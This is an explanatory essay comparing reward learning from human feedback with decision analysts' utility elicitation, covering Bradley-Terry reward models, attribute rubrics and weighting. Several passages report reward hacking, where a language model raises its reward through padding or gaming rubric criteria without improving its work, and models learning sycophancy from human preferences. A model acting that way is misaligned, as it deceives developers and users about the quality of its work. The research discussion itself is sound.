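# What structured utility elicitation can teach reward learning from human feedback

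## How reward models and decision analysts each learn what people want

Reward learning trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare samples of the system's output, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Further training then pushes the system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Decision analysis is older, and has helped executives, doctors and public officials choose between complicated options since the 1970s. A decision analyst interviews the decision-maker and turns the answers into a mathematical function that ranks the options. Both methods assign a number to each option, and both assume that a person's preferences can be represented that way.

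### From a choice between two responses to a score

The method grew out of work on robots and games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two research groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring a goal from comparisons between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to large neural networks. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which behaviour was better. About an hour of these answers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to score with a hand-written formula.

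In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same recipe to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. They collected prompts, the questions and instructions that users type, and about 40 contractors wrote example answers to some of them. GPT-3 first learned to imitate these answers. The resulting model then wrote several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them, acting as annotators (people who compare or rate AI outputs for training data). The simplest version of this task is a choice between two responses. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine at once to save time, since ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives thirty-six. In both versions the annotator makes a holistic judgment, one overall verdict with no separate scores for accuracy,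 tone or length.

To turn the choices into scores, the team took a copy of the language model, removed the final layer that produces words, and trained what remained to output a single number for any prompt and response. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the assumed chance that an annotator chooses A is

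P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until it assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. Suppose the network currently scores A one point above B, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is −ln(0.73), about 0.31, and the next adjustment widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, the penalty is −ln(0.27), about 1.31, and a larger adjustment narrows the gap. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score leaves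 them unchanged, and the zero point is arbitrary.

This formula can represent disagreement between annotators only as a smaller gap in reward. If 73 annotators in 100 choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, whether all 100 were wavering or 73 firmly preferred A and 27 firmly preferred B. This matters in practice because the annotators Ouyang and colleagues trained agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons.

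In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the model from over-optimising an imperfect score, the team subtracted from each score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

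Direct preference optimisation has since made the separate reward model optional by training the language model directly on the comparisons. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, this method still assumes that a reward or utility function lies behind the choices. By late 2026, human comparisons are also only one of several sources of training signal. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes teams that replace them with AI-generated feedback and use automatic checks of correctness in fields such as mathematics. The balance between human and AI data behind the latest models is unknown.

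### A decision analyst's interview

Decision analysis usually starts from a choice somebody has to make. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, divides the work into four parts: structuring the problem, estimating how likely each outcome is, quantifying the decision maker's preferences, and evaluating the options. Keeney considered quantifying preferences the weakest part. Organisations might spend several years of staff time modelling a problem, and the decision maker would then take perhaps a week to think it over and choose.

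A decision analyst instead interviews people about what they want. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) asked Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at an affiliate of the engineering consultancy Woodward-Clyde, what the firm should aim for. The firm's planners wanted to understand their differences of opinion and had no particular decision pending.

Objectives come first. The planning committee began with a broad statement, that employees should be able to realise their personal, professional and financial goals, and split it into narrower aims until each was specific enough to measure. Each narrow aim then needs an attribute, which is a measurable difference between options that the person cares about, and a range from the worst to the best level worth considering. The range for retained earnings, for example, was 0 to 8% of the firm's fees. Keeney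 and Nair looked for a better attribute for each objective, and several times they found one. The committee had been measuring the firm's presence abroad by the number of centres it covered. It switched to the size of the foreign business relative to the American business, because a major reason for expanding abroad was protection against an American recession.

Next, the analyst tests for independence, which means that the person's preferences about some attributes stay the same when the levels of the others change. The result determines how the separate scores can be combined. At Woodward-Clyde, this stage also showed that one attribute was redundant and two served the same aim, so the list was cut from twelve attributes to ten.

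The analyst then works out a curve for each attribute, showing how much better each level is than the worst, by asking the person to compare lotteries with sure outcomes. A lottery is any option whose outcome depends on chance at stated odds. Its certainty equivalent is the sure outcome that the person finds exactly as good. Keeney offered Nair an imaginary coin-toss between retained earnings of 0% and 8%, and Nair judged it as good as 2% for certain, which makes 2% the certainty equivalent. The coin-toss would yield 4% on average, so Nair was willing to give up half the average to avoid the risk.

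Such answers fix points on the curve. If the worst level has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, the coin-toss is worth 0.5, so a sure 2% must be worth 0.5 too. Nair also judged a coin-toss between 2% and 8% to be as good as a sure 4%, which puts 4% halfway between 0.5 and 1, at 0.75. To check that these answers were consistent, Keeney then asked Nair to compare a sure 4% with a gamble offering a 75% chance of 8% and a 25% chance of nothing. Both options are worth 0.75 on the curve, and Nair was indeed indifferent between them.

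After the curves come the weights, which set how much it counts to move each attribute from its worst level to its best. Keeney asked Nair to imagine every attribute at its worst level and say which one he would most like to raise to its best. Nair chose retained earnings first and formal training second. Keeney then turned this order into numbers by asking about exact trade-offs between pairs of attributes.

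Cross-checking and revision happen together at the end, and they sometimes change choices made at the beginning. Keeney calculated what the utility function would imply under several answers to the most influential question, and Nair kept his original answer after seeing the results. But he did change his mind about formal training. The firm measured training as the average number of degrees per professional, counting a bachelor's degree as one, a master's as two and a doctorate as three, and had earlier set the ideal at 2.25. Keeney and Nair drew up a table of what each average would require. If a quarter of the professionals had only a bachelor's degree, an average of 2.25 would require at least half of them to hold doctorates. That share looked too high, so Nair lowered the ideal to 2.1.

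The interview also showed that his trade-offs depended on the length of the period, since high earnings could make up for one bad year elsewhere more easily than for several. Nair later took other committee members through the same procedure, and small adjustments produced a function they could share. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, a more recent treatment, describes the analyst as a process consultant who needs social as well as mathematical skills, and whose clients are not necessarily rational.

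### Value functions and utility functions

The curve for retained earnings is a utility function, which contains more information than a ranking. A value function assigns scores that rank options whose outcomes are certain. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) explains that only the order of these scores matters, so any rescaling that preserves that order will do. A utility function must also rank gambles by the expected value of their scores, which is the average score weighted by probability.

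That extra requirement limits which numbers will work. Squaring every number on Nair's curve keeps the sure outcomes in the same order, with 8% above 2% and 2% above 0%. But 2% now scores 0.25, while the coin-toss between 0% and 8% still averages 0.5, so the squared function ranks the coin-toss higher even though Nair was indifferent between the two. The squared curve is still a valid value function for retained earnings, but it is no longer his utility function.

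A reward model falls between the two. Annotators compare responses that they can read in full, so they only judge outcomes that are certain. Yet training maximises the *expected* score over all the responses that the language model might produce, which is how one would use a utility function. Suppose that one model always writes responses scoring 0, while another scores 1 nine times in ten and −5 the tenth time. The second model has the higher average, 0.4, so training will favour it, leaving aside the penalty for drift. But nobody asked the annotators whether they would accept this lottery, with its one very bad response in ten, for the sake of nine slightly better ones. The −5 reflects how reliably people reject the bad response in a side-by-side comparison, which need not match how much risk of it they would tolerate.

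Expected utility theory rests on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that a utility function can represent any preferences that obey certain axioms. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* grants that the theorem justifies reward models in principle, but argues that its assumptions often fail in this setting, partly because people's preferences change over time and depend on how an interface presents the options.

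### One executive and many annotators

The curve for retained earnings took five questions. At a similar rate, ten curves would take several dozen, in addition to the nine trade-off questions and the independence tests. One person who knew the firm from inside had to answer them all, which is hours of demanding work. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired read a task description of one or two sentences, then spent an average of three to five seconds comparing each pair of clips. Comparing text takes longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), a simple choice between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, so "a few seconds each" describes annotation accurately only when the material is short. Even an annotator who spends seven minutes usually did not write the prompt and has to guess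 what its author wanted.

Decision analysts have also elicited utilities from people other than executives, sometimes from many at once. One study in Keeney's survey used a questionnaire to assess the utility functions of 89 clinicians and 30 parents of children with cleft lip and palate. The survey also describes an interview with a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had no scientific training. The interview went smoothly, and it was among the experiences that led Keeney to suspect that willingness to think hard about the consequences matters more than a quantitative education. Annotators for reward learning therefore may not need to be mathematicians, but paying them for speed discourages this kind of thinking.

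The two procedures also produce very different results. Nair's preferences ended up as ten curves, ten weights and one further constant. Each can be traced to answers he gave, so a colleague who disagrees can say exactly where. The reward model in Ouyang and colleagues' work had six billion parameters, none of which anyone had assigned to accuracy or length. Annotators also recorded details about individual outputs, such as whether a response made up facts, but the formula for fitting the reward model uses only the rankings. However, the reward model can score a poem, a summary or a piece of advice without anyone listing the relevant attributes beforehand, while a formula like Nair's applies only to options that somebody has already described by its attributes.

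It would be useful to know whether a reward model or an elicited utility function better predicts a person's new choices. Reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other annotators. The closest parallel in Keeney's survey is a study of twenty Air Force pilots, whose utility functions for landing covered cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers compared each function with the pilot's own choices in forty pairs of situations and found the results satisfactory, but the survey gives no percentage.

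Reward modelling and decision analysis perhaps differ most in how they treat mistakes. Christiano and colleagues recorded each pair of clips with the contractor's choice, leaving out pairs the contractor could not compare. They allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that any answer was random, and did not go back to the person who had given it. Teams that buy preference data do make revisions, but mostly to instructions and whole batches. Lambert describes contracts with weekly deliveries, in which the buyer expects to throw away a larger share of the early batches while both sides settle what they want. Annotators do not get the chance to change an answer after seeing what it implies, as Nair did with his 2.25 degrees.

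How much this matters depends on what a preference is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than simply looking them up. If so, the table of degrees helped form a preference that had been vague, as well as correcting a slip. A quick first answer may then accurately record a half-formed preference, and collecting more quick answers would not finish forming it.

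Still, several of the analyst's practices don't require an executive or a long conversation. A team using paid annotators and a neural network can still break an overall judgment into attributes, or add a question whose answer should follow from earlier answers. It can also choose each new comparison based on previous answers. Christiano and colleagues tried a crude version of this, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Patient revision with the person is harder to transfer because it takes the time that large-scale collection is meant to save. The question is which of these practices still improve the trained model when many hurried strangers give the answers and nobody can interpret the network that produces the score.

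## Splitting a judgment into attributes

Splitting a judgment into attributes is the easiest of the decision analyst's practices for reward-learning teams to copy, because it changes only the questions annotators see. Several teams have tried it, first with a few fixed attributes and later with a new list for each prompt. Their models have sometimes outperformed single-score models, but the results depend heavily on who wrote the list and what was on it.

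### What makes a good list of attributes

In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard textbook on the method, Keeney and Howard Raiffa give five criteria for a set of attributes. The set should be complete, covering everything important to the decision. It should be operational, so that the people involved understand the levels and can judge with them. It should be decomposable, so that they can think about a few attributes at a time. It should also be non-redundant, so that nothing counts twice, and as small as the other criteria allow.

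*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a request to plan a walking tour for elderly visitors. Suppose that annotators score each reply for accuracy, helpfulness, harmlessness and length. This list looks complete mostly because "helpfulness" can cover whatever the other three leave out. Rest breaks and accessible routes matter a great deal here, but they affect the score only if the annotator thinks of them. Length is easily operational because a computer can count words, while accuracy is operational only if the annotator has time to check facts, such as whether the museum on the route is open on Mondays.

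The list is hard to decompose. A tour that ends at the museum's locked door is unhelpful as well as inaccurate, so annotators cannot score helpfulness until they have settled accuracy. The list is also redundant, because one wrong opening time lowers both scores. It has only four attributes, but one of them, helpfulness, is close to an overall verdict. Replacing helpfulness with rest breaks, accessible routes and interesting stops would fix these faults for this prompt, but the new list would be useless for the next prompt, which might be a request to debug some code.

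Length has a different problem, because hardly anyone wants 300 words for their own sake. Readers want enough detail without spending much time reading. Word count is a proxy for detail, a measurable stand-in that tends to rise and fall with it. A proxy differs from a means, which helps bring about what people want, as looking up opening hours helps make a tour accurate. Decision analysts knowingly use proxies when the real attribute is hard to measure, as when a fire department's response time stands in for lives and property saved. Arriving sooner probably does save more lives, but a language model can easily add words without adding detail. Proxies are therefore riskier in a reward, because training pushes the reward as high as possible.

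### Judging parts and judging wholes

Splitting a judgment makes sense if people judge parts more reliably than wholes. An annotator who compares two walking tours overall has to keep several considerations in mind at once and may neglect all but the most striking one, while an annotator who scores only accuracy has one thing to check. But *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on educational marking in which markers who score each criterion separately are prone to a halo effect, where their overall impression influences every score. People also tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a number to one. A team that replaces overall comparisons with attribute ratings may therefore lose as much by giving up comparison as it gains by splitting.

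Splitting also assumes that a formula combines the parts more consistently than a person does in their head. The best-known evidence is Robyn Dawes's 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. It reviews studies in which people predicted an outcome from a handful of measurements, and compares their predictions with weighted sums of the same measurements. In one study, University of Illinois graduate students predicted other students' grades from ten measures of background, aptitude and personality. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.33 on average, while a formula that weighted every measure equally reached 0.60. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated with the faculty's later ratings of the same students at 0.19, compared with 0.48 for equal weights.

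Even a formula fitted to the judges' own predictions did better than the judges (0.50 against 0.33 at Illinois), because it applied their policy more consistently. Dawes still saw a need for experts to choose the measurements and to know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

Preferences can't be checked against an outside outcome, as predictions of grades can. Decision analysts have therefore mostly tested for convergence, meaning how well a function built from a person's attribute judgments matches the same person's overall ratings. *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1986) reviewed such studies, which typically found correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. That is fairly close agreement, but it doesn't show which judgment to trust when the two differ.

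Yang and colleagues got round this by using documents whose intended order of quality was set in advance. They prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting replies to the arguments in a brief. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, which is a list of criteria, often with points attached. Practising lawyers then judged the documents both ways, giving 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 overall comparisons. The comparisons took less than half the time and recovered the intended order far better. Their average rank correlation with it was 0.908, against 0.150 for the rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The gap was narrower for single judgments, with a success rate of 67% for comparisons and 54% for rubric scores, where guessing would give 50%.

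This is strong evidence that splitting does not always help, since the same pool of experts used both methods on the same tasks. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. The lawyers compared whole documents side by side but scored criteria one document at a time, so some of the gap may come from the advantage of comparing. The rubrics were also written before the documents and may not have covered the ways the three levels differed. A cleaner test would have lawyers compare two documents criterion by criterion.

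Splitting a judgment may also make mistakes visible. *RubricEval* (2026) explains that separate judgments show which requirements a response meets and which it misses, although the total is only as reliable as each of those judgments. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) scored responses on about a dozen qualities and then fitted weights to a dataset of human preferences. Only sycophancy received a negative weight, which reflected people's tendency to prefer the more sycophantic responses. A single-score model could learn the same habit from these choices without anyone noticing. With separate scores, a developer can set the weight for sycophancy to zero or reverse it. Williams found that this slightly lowered accuracy on the dataset, as one would expect if the preferences in the dataset favor flattery.

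### Reward models with several scores

In the early multi-attribute reward models, researchers chose the attributes. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes how Wu and colleagues used detailed human feedback to train separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, and combined the scores in a weighted sum. ArmoRM (2024) scored 19 attributes, including honesty, verbosity and safety, and adjusted their weights to the context. It used several existing datasets, which defined their attributes in incompatible ways.

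ArmoRM scored 90.4% on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. On RubricBench it picked correctly 50.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues chose difficult pairs for RubricBench, and in many of them the worse response was longer or more polished. Two single-score reward models got about 47%, so ArmoRM's 19 attributes gave it little protection against being misled by polish.

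Reward models are usually trained on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which of two responses was better and by how much. The researchers could therefore train several reward models on the same prompts and responses, which removed most of the problem.

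Splitting the judgment into attributes made very little difference on RewardBench, and the best single-score models scored slightly higher. The model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4%, and one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the overall choices scored 91.5%, and a version that learned more from strong preferences than from slight ones scored 92.7%.

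Still, both single-score methods involved attributes to some extent. Helpfulness is close to an overall verdict, but annotators rating it were also thinking about correctness and coherence. The annotators who made the overall choices had just rated both responses on all five attributes, which may have improved their choices. The choices also showed differences that the ratings didn't. When two responses had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The best model in the study was trained first on the helpfulness ratings and then on the choices.

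For NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) replaced attribute ratings with an overall choice and a reason of one or two sentences. The more than 6,400 annotators included specialists in science, programming and languages other than English. The best conventional reward model trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder test than RewardBench, while the same base model trained on the earlier overall choices scored 77.3%. This shows that better overall judgments can improve a reward model a good deal without attribute ratings, though not that dropping the ratings helped, because the prompts and annotators also changed.

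Attribute ratings may be more useful as extra training data than as the final score. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to produce two outputs, an overall score learned from choices and a set of attribute scores learned from ratings. Each kind of data improves the internal representation of the response that both outputs share. The table shows their RewardBench results for a small model, Gemma 2B.

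| Training data | Overall score, trained alone | Attribute average, trained alone | Overall score, trained jointly | Attribute average, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 choices; 240,000 AI-rated responses | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| 40,000 choices; 20,000 human-rated responses | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |

The attribute scores did worst when trained alone, but they also had less data, so the table doesn't show which kind of judgment is better. Attribute ratings did improve the overall score, by 4.6 points in one case and 6.8 in the other.

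Joint training also reduced reward hacking, in which a language model raises its score without improving its work. A language model was trained against each reward model, and the results were graded by a larger reward model, treated as the standard of true quality. With the ordinary single score, quality rose slowly and then fell while the score kept climbing, but with joint training both kept rising. Averaging two separately trained models was less dependable. When the system picked the best of many responses to unfamiliar prompts, the average performed worse than the single score because the attribute model was weak.

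*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) draws a similar contrast using a different type of network. It trained the same design on either overall choices or attribute ratings, and halved the attribute data to match the amounts. Halving the data lowered the average result only from 66.2 to 65.1. Overall choices were more directly useful for telling which of two responses is better, while attribute ratings gave a broader picture of quality.

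Williams tested a purer form of splitting, with comparisons instead of ratings and a separate reward model for each quality. The qualities included factuality, empathy, relevance and conciseness, and Williams chose them partly from principles Anthropic had published for its own models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo read pairs of responses and picked the better one on each quality, with instructions to ignore everything else. The baseline was a single reward model trained on AI choices that followed broader principles.

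The split models predicted human preferences better than the baseline, whichever formula combined their scores. A split model based on GPT-2-medium slightly outperformed a single-score model based on Llama-2-7B, which is about twenty times larger. Crowdworkers also clearly preferred talking to a version of Llama-2-7B trained with the split scores. But the advantage shrank with model size. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the win rate was very high for GPT-2-medium and lower, though still significant, for Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B is tiny by 2026 standards, and Williams suspects that the method would help the largest models less.

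### A fresh list for every prompt

No fixed list suits both a walking tour and a piece of code, so since 2025 many researchers have turned to rubrics written for each prompt. A language model acting as a judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the usual formula turns these verdicts into a reward:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used OpenAI models to write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The models worked from reference answers, which stood in for expert knowledge, and wrote an average of seven or eight criteria per question. The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini judging its answers.

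One of the medical questions is about how much bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula correctly, 3 for showing the calculation step by step, and 5 for recommending the safe dose. So the same arithmetic accounts for 8 of the 22 available points, more than the safe dose does. Gunjal and colleagues wanted rubrics to have broad coverage and criteria that a judge can check in isolation, which roughly correspond to Keeney and Raiffa's "complete" and "operational", but they had no rule against redundancy.

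Even so, the rubrics worked well. Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. A model whose judge simply scored each answer from 1 to 10 reached 23.9%, while one whose judge used rubrics written without reference answers reached 32.0%. Reference answers also helped, since a model whose judge saw them but no rubric scored 31.7%. Rubrics based on reference answers raised this to 35.9%. Rubrics therefore added about 8 points without reference answers and about 4 with them. Human-written rubrics gave 34.8%, so the AI-written ones were about as good when based on reference answers.

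HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which may favour models that have trained on rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where the relative improvement over the simple 1-to-10 score was 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

The study also gives some reasons to be cautious about splitting. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response was concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question. The best results came when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, instead of checking each criterion separately and having a formula add up the results. This is in tension with Dawes's finding that formulas combine information better than people do, though the judge here was a language model and the weights were only rough categories. The judge may also have noticed things that the rubric left out.

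The quality of the criteria seems to matter more than how well the judge applies them. For RubricBench, human annotators wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing any responses. Each criterion covered one requirement, and reviewers removed overlaps. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that judges which wrote their own rubrics picked the better response about 58% of the time at best. Human-written rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. The difficult pairs put holistic judges at a disadvantage, but that cannot explain the gap between self-written and human-written rubrics, because both were applied to the same pairs. The models could check criteria fairly well but were much worse at deciding which criteria mattered, which Dawes left to experts.

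*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that basic AI-written rubrics sometimes made a judge less accurate than using no rubric. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy on one test was 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone, and 72.4% with a method that repeatedly broke broad criteria into narrower ones. On the JudgeBench test, this splitting increased the average rubric from about 7 criteria to about 20, so in this case a longer list was worth the extra checking.

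### Can a network find the attributes by itself?

A large network might not need any of these lists. If people care about accuracy and their choices reflect it, a model with billions of parameters could learn to recognise accuracy from the choices alone. Some evidence fits this view. In Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' comparison, single scores matched or slightly beat five attributes. The same team also trained models to write out the annotators' reasons before choosing a response. These scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while a similar model that learned only which response had won scored 90.0%. The researchers suggest that a model can learn why a response is better more effectively on its own than by following written explanations. Williams's finding that splitting judgments helps larger models less also fits this view.

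Choices do not always contain enough information to separate one attribute from another. Suppose that in the training data every extra correct fact comes with 20 extra words. A score of 1 point per fact and a score of 0.05 points per word then predict the same choices. No network, however large, can determine from those choices which score is right, but training on the second would reward padding. In real data, the number of correct facts and the length are less closely tied, so a network can partly separate them. Separate ratings for accuracy would help further, as long as annotators don't mistake length for accuracy.

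Wang, Zeng and colleagues measured this length bias in practice. When both responses were short, a reward model trained on their English data picked the better one 84.6% of the time. When the worse response was the long version, its accuracy fell to 59.8%. But the accuracy of a model trained on their multilingual data fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, although it was also trained only on overall choices. So the bias isn't inevitable with holistic judgments, and how strongly a reward model relies on length depends on the choices it learns from.

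Attributes can also be derived from the preference data. Yang and colleagues list several recent methods that train a model to write rubrics from human choices, or that derive new criteria from comparisons during training. In Compositional Preference Models, which Williams describes, people name the features, a language model scores them, and only the weights come from preference data, through a regression on human choices. *Open Rubric System* (2026) keeps its criteria as text that people can edit, and has a judge compare two responses on one criterion at a time. This retains the benefit of side-by-side comparison that was lost with the lawyers' rubrics.

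In the master's thesis *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, Bianconi tries to discover attributes without naming any. Annotators may answer that two options are incomparable because each is better in a different respect. These answers would make no sense if only one attribute mattered, so they are evidence of a second, but standard practice discards them. However, Bianconi proves that any model with all the desired properties leads to a fitting problem that is not convex in general, so the usual methods may settle on a poor solution. The experiments cover only artificial data and a simple grid world, and someone would still have to work out what the discovered attributes mean.

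### What a missing attribute costs

Leaving an attribute off the list effectively gives it a weight of zero. If a rubric omits tone, a rude answer and a courteous one earn the same reward. In Dawes's studies, omitting a measurement would often have done little harm, because the others were correlated with it and the formula did not change the applicants. But training changes the responses. If a rubric lists only accuracy, training will always favour an edit that makes a reply slightly more accurate but much harder to read, and the correlation between accuracy and readability in the original responses will break down.

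Gunjal and colleagues got a HealthBench score of 34.9% with rubrics that contained only the essential criteria, slightly below the 37.2% they got with full rubrics. Williams likewise found that reward models became less accurate as principles were removed, starting with the lowest-weighted. Both experiments removed attributes that somebody had already thought of, so they may understate the effect of missing attributes that nobody has thought of. Yang and colleagues mention strategic judgment and persuasive force as qualities of legal work that are difficult to specify in advance.

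*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes rubric rewards as easier to interpret than holistic reward models and less prone to over-optimisation. But a rubric score is still only a stand-in for quality, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as one. Responses may neglect even an attribute that the rubric lists because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes, a weighted sum lets a response make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

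An overall verdict partly protects against gaps in the list, because an annotator can mark a response down for a fault that nobody foresaw. This may partly explain why Zhang, Liu and colleagues got their best results from an overall score that had also learned from attributes, and why Gunjal and colleagues did better with an overall score than with a sum. Annotators can also help repair the list, as Nair did. A team that, like NVIDIA's, collects a short written reason with each choice could search those reasons for qualities its rubrics omit.

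## Setting the weights

An attribute left off the list has a weight of zero, and one that is added needs a weight that reflects how much it should count. Decision analysts have long warned against setting weights by asking people how important each attribute is, because the answer depends on the range over which the attribute varies, which the question doesn't mention.

### Why importance needs a range

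Suppose a team scores responses for accuracy and brevity, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. Response A is 99% accurate and scores 0.2 out of 1 for brevity. Response B is 97% accurate and scores 0.6 for brevity. If the accuracy scale runs from 0 to 100%, A gets 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.753 and B gets 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.859, so B ranks higher.

Now suppose that every response in the data is at least 90% accurate, and the team rescales accuracy so that 90% scores 0 and 100% scores 1. A's accuracy score becomes 0.9 and B's becomes 0.7. With the same weights, A's total score is 0.69 and B's is 0.67, so A wins. The responses are the same, and nobody has changed their mind about how important accuracy is.

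Rescaling changed the exchange rate between the two attributes. One percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.023 of brevity on the first scale and ten times as much, 0.23, on the second. A is two points more accurate and B is 0.4 briefer, so A should win only if a point of accuracy is worth more than 0.2 of brevity, which is true only on the second scale. To keep its original exchange rate, the team should have divided accuracy's weight by ten when it rescaled. With the weights adjusted to add up to 1 again, accuracy would get about 0.19 and brevity about 0.81.

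*Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) gives the example of asking whether saving money or saving lives is more important. People can answer, but the question is meaningless until someone specifies how much money and how many lives. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, applies the same reasoning to buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal to most buyers, but if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe, it should have a low weight.

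### Swings and trade-offs

Swing weighting asks people to compare improvements across each attribute's full range. Keeney, for example, asked Nair which attribute he would most like to raise from its worst level to its best. That improvement is called a swing, and the attribute's weight measures how much the swing is worth. In Morton's example, a house buyer is choosing among homes that cost between £120,000 and £220,000, have between 500 and 700 square feet, and differ in how close they are to the centre and whether they have character.

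The buyer first imagines a house with the worst level of everything. It costs £220,000, lies in the outermost zone, has no character and measures 500 square feet. A fairy godmother offers to raise the features to their best levels one at a time, and the buyer chooses the order, in this example price, closeness, size and character. The buyer then says how much each improvement is worth compared with the first, which counts as 1, answering 0.85 for closeness, 0.5 for size and 0.3 for character. Dividing each number by the total, 2.65, gives weights of 0.38, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11.

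Trade-off questions give the same weights without asking the buyer for a ratio. The buyer compares a small house (£120,000 and 500 square feet) with a large one (£220,000 and 700 square feet) and prefers the small one. The analyst raises the small house's price until the buyer has no preference between the two, at £180,000. On the buyer's value curve for price, £180,000 scores 50 out of 100. The small house now has 50 points for price and none for size, while the large one has none for price and 100 for size. Since the buyer values the two houses equally, size must have half the weight of price, which agrees with the swing answer.

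An analyst could use the same questions to choose between responses A and B. Suppose an annotator prefers a response with 100% accuracy and the worst brevity to one with 90% accuracy and the best brevity. The analyst lowers the accuracy of the first until the annotator is indifferent between the two, say at 94%. If every point of accuracy counts equally, 94% is 0.4 of the way from 90% to 100%, so brevity has 0.4 times the weight of accuracy. The weights are then 0.71 for accuracy and 0.29 for brevity, and A scores 0.70 to B's 0.67. If the accuracy scale ran from 0 to 100% instead, a consistent annotator would have to give accuracy 25 times the weight of brevity, and A would still score higher.

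*Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) reports that students say they understand swing weights but then go back to weighting by importance when they think they know the attributes well. The paper's remedy is a grid with importance along the top and the size of the range down the side. People place each attribute in a cell before assigning it a number, which makes them consider both and leaves a record of their reasons.

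### How well people adjust to ranges

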